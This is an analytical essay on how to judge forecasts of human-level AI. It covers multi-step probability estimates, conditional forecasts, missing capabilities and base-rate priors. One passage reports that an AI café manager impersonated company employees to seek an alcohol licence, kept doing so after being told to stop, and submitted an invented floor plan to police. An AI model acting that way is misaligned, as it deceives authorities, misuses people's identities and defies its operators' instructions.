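Multiplying steps still has some merit. The blogger jefftk defended the practice in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* after Yudkowsky had used one of jefftk's own estimates as a bad example. In the forum thread, jefftk added that businesses routinely estimate sales by working out what share of visitors gets past each stage, and do better than by guessing the total. But those businesses can count their visitors, while forecasters of human-level AI have no large set of past attempts to count, so an error in one of the ten figures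 can go unnoticed.

Multiplying ten probabilities doesn't have to produce a tiny number. Ten equal steps give 50% if each has a probability of about 93%, whereas steps of about 58% give the paper's 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast substantially higher chances for dates after 2043. Sanders argued that the low result came from honest uncertainty about the steps, and that critics were the ones claiming great confidence.

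A reader might reasonably be only half convinced, because people who feel unsure tend to pick a middling number for each step. Ten steps at 80% give 11%, but splitting each step in two and again writing 80% would give about 1% for the same outcome. A step that deserves 60% should instead be split into two steps of about 77%. Anyone using a list like this should therefore merge some steps, estimate the merged ones afresh and see whether the answer stays about the same. They can also suppose that the first five steps have succeeded and ask whether the remaining odds still look right.

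By the end of their exchange, Sanders and Paul agreed that their main disagreement was over how quickly AI would accelerate its own development. Paul thought automating research would greatly shorten the wait for everything else on the list, including robots. Sanders expected the work that remained hard to automate to hold progress back. If AI did half the work of a 400-person laboratory, the effect at first would be like having 800 people. That would be useful but not revolutionary, and the laboratory would still need chips for its experiments.

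### What has changed since 2023

The step on methods has become more likely. In 2023 Sanders thought the field clearly lacked the methods and data for AGI, but AI agents have since had successes in programming and mathematics. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei wrote that models that could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier now do most of the programming at the leading AI firms. This progress raises the chance that machines can learn nearly any human task, although most human tasks are not programming or mathematics.

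It is weaker evidence about the speed of learning. Sanders doubted that AI would quickly learn skills that depend on slow or costly feedback from the real world, such as teaching children to swim or running a company. He attributed the delay to repeatedly putting a system to work, collecting data and retraining it. A computer can check a proof or a program quickly, so Sanders would have predicted success there anyway. A reader who raised the first three steps as above, but left the learning step at 40%, would get 2.2% instead of 4.5%.

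AI also looks more likely to be cheap to run. Companies would be less willing to let AI write most of their code if it cost far more than their programmers, though some might pay extra for speed. Sanders conceded in 2023 that lowering the estimate of the brain's computation by a factor of ten to a hundred would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. That change alone would bring the overall result to between 0.6% and 0.9%.

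The industry's heavy spending on infrastructure supports the step on chips and power. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders already assumed much faster building than in 2023 when they gave that step 46%, so only growth beyond what they expected should raise the estimate. Robots have benefited least from recent successes, because writing proofs and programs doesn't involve physical work.

Sanders had also said in advance what would change the forecast, using self-driving cars as the test. The forecast would stay the same if robotaxis operated across the United States by 2030 but were rare elsewhere. It would fall if the cars still struggled in crowded car parks, and rise a great deal if they could quickly learn the roads and signs of any new country. Few forecasters do this, and it lets readers check the reasoning years before 2043.

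More than three of the twenty years have also passed without a war over Taiwan, a severe depression or another pandemic like Covid. If those risks were spread evenly over the period, counting only the remaining years would raise the result by about a tenth, from 0.40% to 0.44%. But a deliberate slowdown has become more likely, which lowers the result.

### A forecast that assumes nobody slows down

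A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that all its forecasts would now describe what happens if AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". In earlier documents, it had implied that its dates allowed for government intervention and similar delays. The group admitted that its members had not in practice thought much about the question, and that some had been assuming there would be no such delays. Their earlier dates may therefore have rested on different assumptions, which would make them hard to compare.

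The condition has become harder to take for granted. Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, and Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

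A slowdown would be harder to arrange than to call for. In the June essay, Amodei compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree so slow that it needs a day to say hello. The effect of a slowdown would also depend on the forecast's date. Four waits of 60 to 90 days would add eight to twelve months if no useful work continued during them. That could make a forecast for 2028 wrong, but would hardly affect one for 2043 unless the project was already running late.

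To turn a conditional forecast into an ordinary one, a reader has to supply the missing probabilities:

chance by year t = (chance of no slowdown × chance by t without one) + (chance of a slowdown × chance by t with one)

Suppose a forecaster gives some milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows AI development. A reader who thinks a slowdown is 40% likely, and that it would cut the chance to 20%, should put the overall chance at 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%. The forecaster and the reader can agree about the technology and still give different numbers, because the reader's number includes the possibility of a slowdown.

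The conditional version is worth publishing because a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what will happen if it does nothing. A forecast that already includes a guess about the government's decision is less useful for that. One forum commenter wanted to leave regulation out of the ten-step estimate for the same reason. Doing so raises the estimate from 0.40% to 0.57%, so expectations about regulation explain very little of why Allyn-Feuer and Sanders disagree with people who expect human-level AI within a few years.

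The drawback of a conditional forecast is that it's harder to prove wrong, because it doesn't apply if its condition fails. No real industry exactly meets the condition "as fast as is technically feasible". Companies delay releases for testing, investors hesitate, and local authorities refuse permission for power lines. A forecaster whose date passes could blame any of these. The AI Futures Project's November wording assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so accidental delays wouldn't excuse a missed date, but it doesn't define "substantial". A reader should ask for a threshold, such as a legal limit on training or a delay of more than six months, and for the forecaster's estimate of how likely it is to be crossed.

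## Find the steps for which no method is known

The premise about methods is the hardest to check, because a forecaster can't point to a method that nobody has found. Critics of early dates usually name particular abilities that they think present training will not produce. The recurring ones are learning continually on the job, learning from few examples, understanding the physical world, doing long and poorly specified work, moving skilfully, and having original ideas. If the target requires one of these abilities and nobody knows how to produce it, the forecast depends on a method that has not been found.

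### What 76% of researchers doubted

Critics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), 475 people from the wider field answered the survey, and a panel of 24 experienced researchers drew on it for a report the society published in March 2025. One question was whether "scaling up" current AI approaches could lead to AGI. Scaling up means adding computing power, data and training without changing the basic method. Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* that 76% of respondents thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

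Landymore's headline calls scaling a "dead end", which goes further than the question did, because a method can be insufficient by itself and still provide most of what is needed. The question also covered every current approach, but The Decoder's headline narrowed it to language models. The question didn't mention dates, so someone who answered "very unlikely" could consistently expect the missing idea to be found next year.

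About two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies, according to AAAI (2025). Academics have less money at stake in scaling than the companies do, but they also see less of the companies' unreleased work. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people. Only 31%, for example, answered the questions about robots and other AI with a body.

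The survey's age is a bigger problem. When respondents answered, companies had only recently begun the kind of training that later produced working agents. Some may have counted that training as a current approach and others as a new one. The survey is good evidence that doubts about scaling were widespread among researchers in early 2025, but we can't tell from it whether the doubters would give the same answer now.

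### Sorting the steps

The 76% figure doesn't identify what is missing. For that, a reader has to take the abilities one at a time and ask how far anyone has got with each. There are four possibilities:

- **Shown and improving with scale:** existing systems have the ability to a useful degree, and more computing power, data and training keep adding to it.
- **Shown only in the small:** something works in a laboratory, a simulation or a few trials, but nobody knows what it would take to make it dependable.
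- **Named but with no method:** people can describe the ability, but nobody has demonstrated a way to produce it.
- **Not yet named:** the ability is necessary, and nobody has noticed that it is missing.

A known route to human-level AI can include abilities that are improving with scale, but an ability for which no method is known needs a new idea. Abilities shown only on a small scale are hard to classify, because some will need only money and effort while others will turn out to need a new idea too.

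| Ability | Placing in December 2026 | What would move it up |
|---|---|---|
| Long, well-specified work, such as programming | Shown and improving with scale | |
| Original results that a computer can check | Shown and improving with scale | |
| Learning continually on the job | Shown only in the small | A leading model that is much better at a job after three months of doing it |
| Long, poorly specified work | Shown only in the small | An AI-run business that makes a profit against human competitors |
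| Models of the physical world | Shown only in the small | Reliable planning of unfamiliar physical tasks outside a laboratory |
| Skilled movement | Shown only in the small | Robots that do ordinary chores in homes they have never seen |
| Learning from few examples | Named but with no method | A model that masters an unfamiliar skill with as little practice as a person |
| Original ideas that nobody can check quickly | Named but with no method | A new theory that specialists adopt in a field without quick tests |
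| Unknown | Not yet named | |

How much a gap matters depends on the event. Clumsy robots rule out HLMI, for example, but not the Automated Coder.

### Learning on the job

The numbers inside a language model normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can use what someone tells it for the rest of the conversation, but it won't remember it the following week unless other software saves a note. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) that a new employee improves a great deal in the first few months, while a model quickly stops getting better at the job.

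Catastrophic forgetting makes it hard to fix this problem by continuing to train the model while it works. Adjusting the model's weights to suit new material damages what it had already learned.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding success), thinks continual learning is essential. He argues that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its picture of it. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton rates language models as about a quarter of intelligence, and that he and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience.

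Yet Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. Because one of the best-known believers in this gap thinks the beginnings of a method already exist, the table lists continual learning as shown at small scale. Sutton has a company to promote, and a cure still has to work in a model the size of today's leading ones. Others working on the problem include Yejin Choi, a critic of scaling laws. According to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*, her research also covers test-time training, in which a model adjusts itself to the task it is given.

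It's less clear that human-level AI needs continual learning in this form. Software can save notes for a model to reread, and its developer can train a new version every few months. Whether that is enough depends on how much of an experienced worker's value can be written down. A worker can write down a list of suppliers, but probably not a feel for which customers are about to leave.

### Learning from few examples

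People also learn new things from very little practice. Language models can copy a pattern from a few examples if it resembles something in their training, but they do much worse than people on unfamiliar tasks.

Reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the recent gains, is especially inefficient. The model makes many attempts at a hard problem, and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful ones. An attempt may run to hundreds of pages and end in a single verdict, right or wrong, which carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show which page contained the mistake. When a model learns to predict text, by contrast, it gets a correction at every word. Wiblin cites an estimate by the researcher Toby Ord that this kind of reinforcement learning might yield as little as a millionth as much per unit of computing power as training on text did.

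François Chollet has long made this point. He co-founded the ARC Prize, a contest built on puzzles whose rules the solver has to work out from a few examples. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted an older remark in which he complained that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the field into language models.

Needing many attempts to learn a skill is a small drawback where a model can practice quickly. In programming, for example, it can attempt a problem a million times overnight. Sanders argued that the inefficiency matters where feedback is slow or expensive. No one has publicly demonstrated a general way to learn unfamiliar skills with as little practice as people need, so no method is known for this step. A forecaster can get around this only by arguing that simulated practice, or skills carried over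 from other work, will make up for the shortage of real examples.

### Working agents without the breakthrough

Late 2025 provides an unusually clear test of this kind of argument. In October, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies could not yet give an AI agent the work of an employee because agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly and lacked continual learning, so "you can't just tell them something and they'll remember it". Karpathy thought fixing all this would take about a decade, an intuition he drew from some 15 years of watching other people's predictions. *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025) quotes him as saying "it just feels like a decade to me".

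In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin recalls that several of Patel's guests had made similar arguments that autumn. They said AI couldn't do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable, learned continually, grew up the way animals do, or was redesigned in some other major way.

Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. During December, tens of thousands of programmers found that they could leave it to do substantial projects on its own. Some posted whole games and apps that it had built over 10 or 20 hours from one short request. Two months after the interview, Karpathy admitted that he had never felt "this much behind as a programmer".

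Wiblin could find no progress in those two months on continual learning, world models or any of the other supposed obstacles. His explanation is that developers used more data and computing power, and the models made fewer mistakes. A small improvement of this kind can have a large effect on long jobs. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, each with the same chance p of success, and one mistake ruins it:

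chance of finishing the job = p^100

An agent that gets 97% of its steps right finishes about 5% of such jobs. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the formula underestimates their success rate, but it explains how steady progress can look sudden. Delegating becomes worthwhile when the success rate passes some threshold, and many people then notice at once.

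Wiblin's account slightly simplifies what happened. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) responded to the same interview in October by writing that agents able to replace people were certainly not coming that year, but that good coding agents were "here already". Karpathy was also using coding agents then, Fortune (2025) reported, though he thought they were far behind human workers. The threshold had therefore been close for some people before December, and Karpathy's ten-year forecast was for something more demanding than programming. Agents still don't learn on the job as an employee does, so nobody has fully refuted that forecast.

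Anthropic had also trained its models specifically on tasks for agents. In January, Wiblin stressed that any success would come from that training, not from mathematical skills generalizing on their own. Over the previous two years, companies had also changed how they trained models generally, by adding large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. But between October and December, no one made the discovery that critics had said was necessary.

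Karpathy was right that agents were failing but, at least for programming, wrong about why. A system may fail at something because it makes too many small errors, which more training can fix, and it's easy to blame the failure instead on an ability that people have and the system lacks. When someone claims that AI "needs" continual learning, or anything else, readers should ask how that person has ruled out small errors as the cause.

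### A vending machine, a shop and a café

Computers can check programs, so developers can reward a model automatically for each success. By contrast, a manager's decision may take months to show its effects, and even then it can be hard to tell whether it was right. In early 2025 many people in the industry hoped that training on checkable problems would make models better at everything else. Wiblin reports that the hope faded during the year. Models that reasoned much better about mathematics and code were not suddenly able to book a flight or organise an event.

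Several experiments in 2026 tested how well AI could do this messier work. Wiblin collected the results up to early July and arranged them roughly from the tidiest to the most realistic.

In OpenAI's GDPval, models carry out well-defined office tasks from 44 professions, written by people with at least 14 years' experience. In September 2025, the best models beat the human professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. The later graders were AI models, and people might have rated the model less favorably, but the improvement on these tasks is too large to dismiss.

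Vending-Bench 2 comes closer to testing a whole job. A model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine, and has to make as much money as it can. In a year, the amount models finished with rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000. The test's designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. The score is a poor basis for extrapolation, even though another year of tenfold growth would more than close that gap. The best strategy is peculiar, since it involves persuading suppliers to almost give away their stock. Some newer models also did worse because their developers had trained them to avoid ruthless tactics.

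The AI Village gives models projects in the real world. Over more than a year, the models raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 of merchandise, recruited 39 people for an experiment and attracted 23 to an event in a San Francisco park. Earlier models lost track of what they were doing, while the 2026 models stayed on task but spent far too much time planning. On AA-Briefcase, a new test involving a month of office work spread across thousands of disorganised files, the leading model met all of a task's requirements about 3% of the time.

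The most ambitious trials came from Andon Labs, which put AI in charge of a real shop in San Francisco and a real café in Stockholm. The café's AI manager, Mona, hired two baristas and managed them through a messaging app. It arranged the electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for permission to put seats outside, using a floor plan it had invented. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee when applying for an alcohol licence, and after being told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. It sometimes missed the deadline for the day's food order, leaving the café with nothing to sell. It bought 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them, and tinned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones kept going off.

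In about two months the café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. If sales were its only income, it spent about $26,000, roughly two and a half times its sales. At the San Francisco shop, run by a version of Claude called Luna, the balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in around three months, mostly because of the rent. Luna handled daily operations fairly well, except that it ordered too many toilet seats for the bathroom and put the extras on sale, but it gave almost no thought to long-term strategy.

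The losses are weaker evidence than they seem. Most new cafés run by people also fail, Andon Labs had no human manager running an identical café for comparison, and two businesses over a few months are a tiny sample. The kinds of mistake are more informative than the losses, because many human managers lose money but few send the police a made-up floor plan.

Wiblin's verdict was that AI had gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure". That is real progress, so poorly specified work counts as shown on a small scale rather than as lacking any method. But models did much better on GDPval, where they beat experienced professionals at defined tasks within a few months of failing to order the food. A forecaster who uses scores on checkable tasks to predict when AI will do whole jobs has to explain why the skill will carry over, and the evidence from 2026 does little to support that explanation.

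It may still be right. Nobody outside the companies knows how much training on checkable tasks improves AI's performance on other tasks. More of the same training could be enough for human-level management if the effect is strong, but if it's weak, AI could become superhuman at programming and remain mediocre at managing a café. Nobody can tell whether AI's performance on messy work is catching up with its performance on tidy work or falling further behind, because no test measures both on the same scale. Wiblin considers this one of the most important open questions for predicting AI's effects.

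### The physical world

Yann LeCun objects in The Korea Herald's *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (2026) that language models have no reliable grasp of physical cause and effect, though he accepts that they capture a good deal of what is in text, images and video. AI can prove theorems, but robots struggle with housework that a ten-year-old can do without training.

LeCun supports this with a calculation, which 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news report, sets out. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, of about three bytes each. That is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds up to 100, and it's nearly all the text publicly available online. A child has been awake for about 16,000 hours by the age of four, and LeCun puts the flow of data through the optic nerves at about two megabytes a second:

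16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A four-year-old has taken in about as much raw data through sight alone as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that training only on text will never produce human-level AI.

The calculation is correct but doesn't establish that much. Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since one second of looking at a kitchen is nearly the same as the next. Children who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still develop human intelligence. They do touch and move things, however, so the argument may be stronger if it is about acting rather than seeing. AAAI's chapter on AI with a body argues that a system can't learn how to act by only reading or watching, and that acting lets it test its ideas about what causes what. It adds that a body isn't strictly necessary for this.

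LeCun left Meta to build an alternative and raised a reported $1 billion for it, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026). His company, AMI Labs, is developing world models, which predict how the surroundings will change in response to an action. A machine with a good world model could simulate different series of actions and choose one that reaches its goal, even in situations it has never practised. In October 2026, Quentin Garrido, a researcher at the company, proposed combining world models with faster systems that choose a robot's movements. Garrido cited a study with a 70% success rate on robot tasks, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (김, 2026).

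Seven successes in ten attempts show that a method works, but a household wouldn't keep a robot that failed three times in ten. World models have therefore been demonstrated only on a small scale, and so has skilled movement. The two problems are partly separate, because a robot may correctly predict that a glass will break if it falls and still be unable to pick it up.

The AAAI chapter was fairly hopeful about both. It suggested that the field might already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks for a human-level robot, and saw no intrinsic obstacle. Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects full automation much later than the leading companies do, also expects quick progress on simple chores. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil predicts that by next year AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Like a good result on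 a coding test, that would be limited evidence of broader ability, because folding laundry is one of the more well-defined household tasks.

### Original ideas

AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, which makes it hard to argue that it only repeats what people have written. LeCun now makes exceptions for mathematics and software development. In Seoul in October, he said that in other fields current AI replays knowledge that people have already accumulated, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

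Those two fields are also where a computer can check the result. A system can pursue thousands of unlikely ideas if a reliable check shows which ones worked. In economics or philosophy no such check exists, and a bad idea can survive for decades among clever people. It therefore makes sense to split original ideas into two rows of the table, by whether anyone can test them quickly.

AI research lies somewhere between the two. Anthropic looked at handpicked cases in which its researchers thought they had taken a wrong direction, and found that its model Claude Mythos would have suggested a better one 64% of the time. Wiblin notes that the human had already gone wrong in these cases. Where researchers thought they had chosen well, the model's suggestion was better only 20% of the time. AI models judged the suggestions. A better suggestion one time in five is useful to a laboratory, but choosing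 the next experiment is a much smaller achievement than having the idea that creates a new line of research.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in a paper that language models lack the creative leap of human genius, 杨 reports. Zahavy proposes letting AI run physical simulations so that it develops an intuition for reality before it writes equations. Nobody has yet shown that this produces new theories. Until someone does, coming up with ideas that are hard to check quickly should be counted among the abilities for which no method is known.

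Most human research doesn't need genius. Wiblin observes that mathematicians usually make progress by applying familiar tools methodically to new problems. Creative leaps are therefore a necessary step in a forecast of AI that matches Einstein, but not in a forecast of AI that does ordinary research.

### Gaps that nobody has named

There is some evidence that AI lacks abilities that nobody has yet noticed are missing. The discussions of autumn 2025 were about large obstacles such as continual learning. But when AIs began managing businesses, they also had more ordinary problems, such as planning for too long, buying things as soon as they thought of them, and failing to step back and ask how the business could make money. Nobody could have seen these problems while models were still losing track of the task in the first few minutes. More will probably appear as AI gets further into real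 jobs.

Some of these faults will disappear with further training, as the unreliability of coding agents did. Others may have a deeper cause, such as the gap David Deutsch suspects in our understanding of knowledge. Forecasters can't measure how many faults are of each kind. If they assign zero probability to gaps nobody has named yet, they are in effect claiming that the present list is complete.

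People who agree about the gaps can disagree about how much they delay human-level AI. Patel has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic ways of learning and that this limits their usefulness. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he stands by that and calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030, through AI that improves itself. Both views can be right only if machines can do AI research before they have all the abilities on the list. Programming is only part of that research, and nobody knows how much of the rest requires the ability of the best human researchers, or whether very large numbers of fast, moderately able systems would be enough. If they are enough, AI could find the missing techniques, but otherwise people will still have to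 find them.

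## Ask whether an undiscovered method can be dated

A timeline that depends on a missing technique is partly a forecast of when someone will invent it. Some philosophers hold that such a forecast can't be rational, because predicting a piece of knowledge would require already having it. If they are right, any date that rests on an undiscovered method is speculation. But forecasters can try to estimate how often discoveries happen, even without knowing what they will be.

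### The argument from the wheel

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the argument its best-known form in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. By historicism he meant the belief, held by many Marxists among others, that history follows a course which social science can work out in advance. Popper thought he had shown this to be impossible "for strictly logical reasons", a phrase quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?* The core of his argument is short:

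1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

Almost everyone accepts the first premise, so the argument depends on the second. Popper defended it by imagining a scientist or calculating machine that tries to predict its own future results. If it works out today what it will discover tomorrow, it has made the discovery today, so the calculation either fails or comes too late to be a prediction.

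Alasdair MacIntyre retold one of Popper's examples in *After Virtue* (1981). Somebody in the Old Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that nobody else can invent the wheel now, because describing it has already invented it.

The same thing would happen to a forecaster who predicted that by 2035 someone would find the method that lets machines learn a new skill with as little practice as people need. The forecaster couldn't say what the method is. If they could, it would no longer be missing, and they would have a research plan to test.

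MacIntyre applied the argument only to radically new concepts. The flying machines Jules Verne foresaw don't qualify, because anyone who knows what birds and machines are can combine the two ideas. MacIntyre also applied it only to predictions that rest on reasons, so it doesn't rule out the lucky guesses people have always made about the future.

David Deutsch, who thinks AI needs a new understanding of knowledge, drew a related distinction between prediction and prophecy in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He defined a prediction as a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, such as an astronomer's date for an eclipse, and a prophecy as a claim to know what nobody can know yet. People in 1900, he pointed out, had not thought of nuclear power at all, so they did not even consider it unlikely. He concluded that nobody can assign a probability to an outcome that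 depends on future knowledge. Someone playing Russian roulette can work out the odds because the possible outcomes are known, but nobody can list the ideas that people have yet to have.

### What the argument leaves open

Popper and MacIntyre are right that nobody can deduce what a radically new discovery will be, but that doesn't rule out saying something about when it will come. MacIntyre gave a useful example while discussing a different problem, the difficulty of predicting one's own decisions. A chess player knows from experience that they and their identical twin always make the same move in the same endgame. If the player learns that the twin faced this position yesterday, the player can predict making "the same move as my brother", but not whether it will be a knight move or a bishop move. Whether someone can predict an event therefore depends on how they describe it. The claim "Someone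 will find a way for machines to learn on the job" describes a discovery by what it will do, so a person can have reasons to believe the claim without knowing how the discovery will work.

Popper allowed that social scientists could predict what would happen under stated conditions. He claimed only that they could not predict history to the extent that new knowledge shaped it. A Mises Wire article questioning Popper's argument mentions a similar defence of Marx, that he described tendencies rather than inevitable events. A forecaster who gives human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 isn't calling it inevitable either.

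MacIntyre made a stronger claim about mathematics, that its future is unpredictable as a matter of logic. He imagined a program that could pick out statements nobody has yet proved but someone will prove within ten years. He argued that such a program would need a procedure for telling provable statements from the rest, and the logician Alonzo Church had shown in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every statement of arithmetic. But the program has to identify only some of the statements, as MacIntyre says himself, and Church's theorem doesn't rule out a program that is right about some of them, or right nine times in ten. MacIntyre admitted that his premise was controversial and that he had offered no strict proof.

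MacIntyre also accepted that discoveries can be studied statistically. Scholars since Francis Galton in the nineteenth century had explained why certain periods produced more discoveries than others, and he thought some of that work was well established. *Notes on After Virtue* (2025), a reader's chapter-by-chapter summary, lists statistical regularities among the things he thought made social life predictable, even when nobody can explain them. For example, a life insurer knows roughly how many customers will die next year, but not which ones.

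Deutsch's objection is harder to answer, because insurers have seen many deaths but nobody has seen the invention of human-level AI. A radically new idea may not resemble the earlier ones that a forecaster counts. This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but a judgement is still needed without one. A government that plans a thirty-year pension system without considering AI is acting as if human-level AI were unlikely in that time. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a study for Open Philanthropy, described his probabilities as "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances". Such a number records how confident someone is and lets others see what that confidence is based on.

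The argument rules out a narrow date. The amount of work left depends on what the missing method is, so someone who doesn't know the method can't calculate that amount as NASA's planners did for the Moon landing. A forecaster who says an undiscovered method will arrive in 2031, give or take a year, is prophesying in Deutsch's sense, but one who spreads the probability over several decades may not be.

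### Wilbur Wright and Ernest Rutherford

Two famous stories suggest that even the people trying to make a discovery may not know how near it is, though both stories have been embellished in retelling.

In August 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright left their camp at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, after their glider had produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. In a 1908 speech in Paris, when he was famous enough to joke about his "impotence as a prophet", Wilbur recalled telling his brother in 1901 that "man would not fly for fifty years". They flew in December 1903. Other versions have him saying that people would not fly in the brothers' lifetime, or not for a thousand years. Wilbur was discouraged in 1901, but the exact forecast depends on memory.

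The Wrights turned out to lack good measurements. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested around 200 model wings, and found that the published figures they had relied on were wrong. They already had a working idea for steering. Much of the remaining work was what Armstrong and Sotala call grind, though to the Wrights it had looked like a missing insight.

Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester in September 1933 that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London. While waiting for a traffic light, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing two more neutrons that split further atoms. Popular accounts say this happened the next day. Szilard told the story decades later and gave no exact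 date, but he applied for a patent in March 1934, so he had the idea within six months of the speech.

Rutherford was less wrong than the story suggests. He was speaking about the known method, firing particles at atoms and hoping for a hit, and he was right that it would always use more energy than it released. The historian John Jenkin has also found evidence that Rutherford privately advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject. Szilard had only part of the answer, since he did not know which element would work, and he spent time on the wrong ones. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence that uranium splits in December 1938. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after the speech.

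Both cases affect how to read present-day pessimism about AI. An expert who says that no known method will work gives evidence about known methods, where expertise counts for a good deal. To say that human-level AI is therefore decades away is to make a further claim, about methods the expert doesn't know. Rutherford could be right about the methods he knew even though what people took to be his forecast about undiscovered ones was badly wrong.

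These stories can't show that experts are usually too pessimistic. People repeat them because success followed so soon, and they don't tell stories about inventors who correctly predicted that success would take fifty years. Experts can also be too optimistic. Homi Bhabha predicted fusion power within twenty years, and more than seventy years later we still don't have it.

### Counting the years of failure

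If insiders' impressions are unreliable, a forecaster can start from a cruder measure, how long people have tried and failed. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the rule for this around 1800 by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day and that, before any sunrises are observed, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability that it rises tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2).

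Davidson turned the rule round and applied it to AGI, by which he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe who had gone into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field, and had since heard only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived. By 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, so Laplace's rule put the chance of failing again in the next year at 65/66. Over the sixteen years to 2036 the chance of failing every time is:

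65/66 × 66/67 × 67/68 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

That leaves a 20% chance of success by 2036, which Davidson thought much too high. The rule starts out too optimistic. With no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, which nobody at Dartmouth had grounds to believe.

He therefore let the forecaster choose the starting chance. Call it 1/k. In the simplest version, each failed year adds one to the bottom of the fraction, so after n failures the chance for the next year is 1/(k + n). Multiplying the yearly chances of failure, as above, makes all the middle terms cancel and leaves:

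chance of success within m more years = m / (k − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where k is 2. For larger values, k is roughly the number of years within which a forecaster at the start would have given success an even chance. For example, if k is 100, the formula gives a 50.3% chance of success within the first hundred years.

Counting from 1956 to 2026 gives n = 70. With k at 100, the chance of AGI within the next 20 years is 20/(99 + 70 + 20), or about 11%. Within 50 years it is 23%, and within 100 years 37%. Someone who thinks the problem was harder to begin with and sets k at 300 gets 5%, 12% and 21% for the same periods.

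These figures are small but not negligible. Someone who knows nothing about neural networks and has only the record of failure to go on should not dismiss the possibility of human-level AI within fifty years. But that record alone gives no support to a date in the next two or three years.

### The choices that decide the answer

The formula is exact, but its inputs are matters of judgement, and a forecaster can get very different results by changing them.

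| First-year chance | Counting from | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1956 | 22% | 41% | 58% |
| 1 in 100 | 1956 | 11% | 23% | 37% |
| 1 in 300 | 1956 | 5% | 12% | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1956 | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 2000 | 14% | 29% | 44% |
| 1 in 10 | 2012 | 47% | 68% | 81% |

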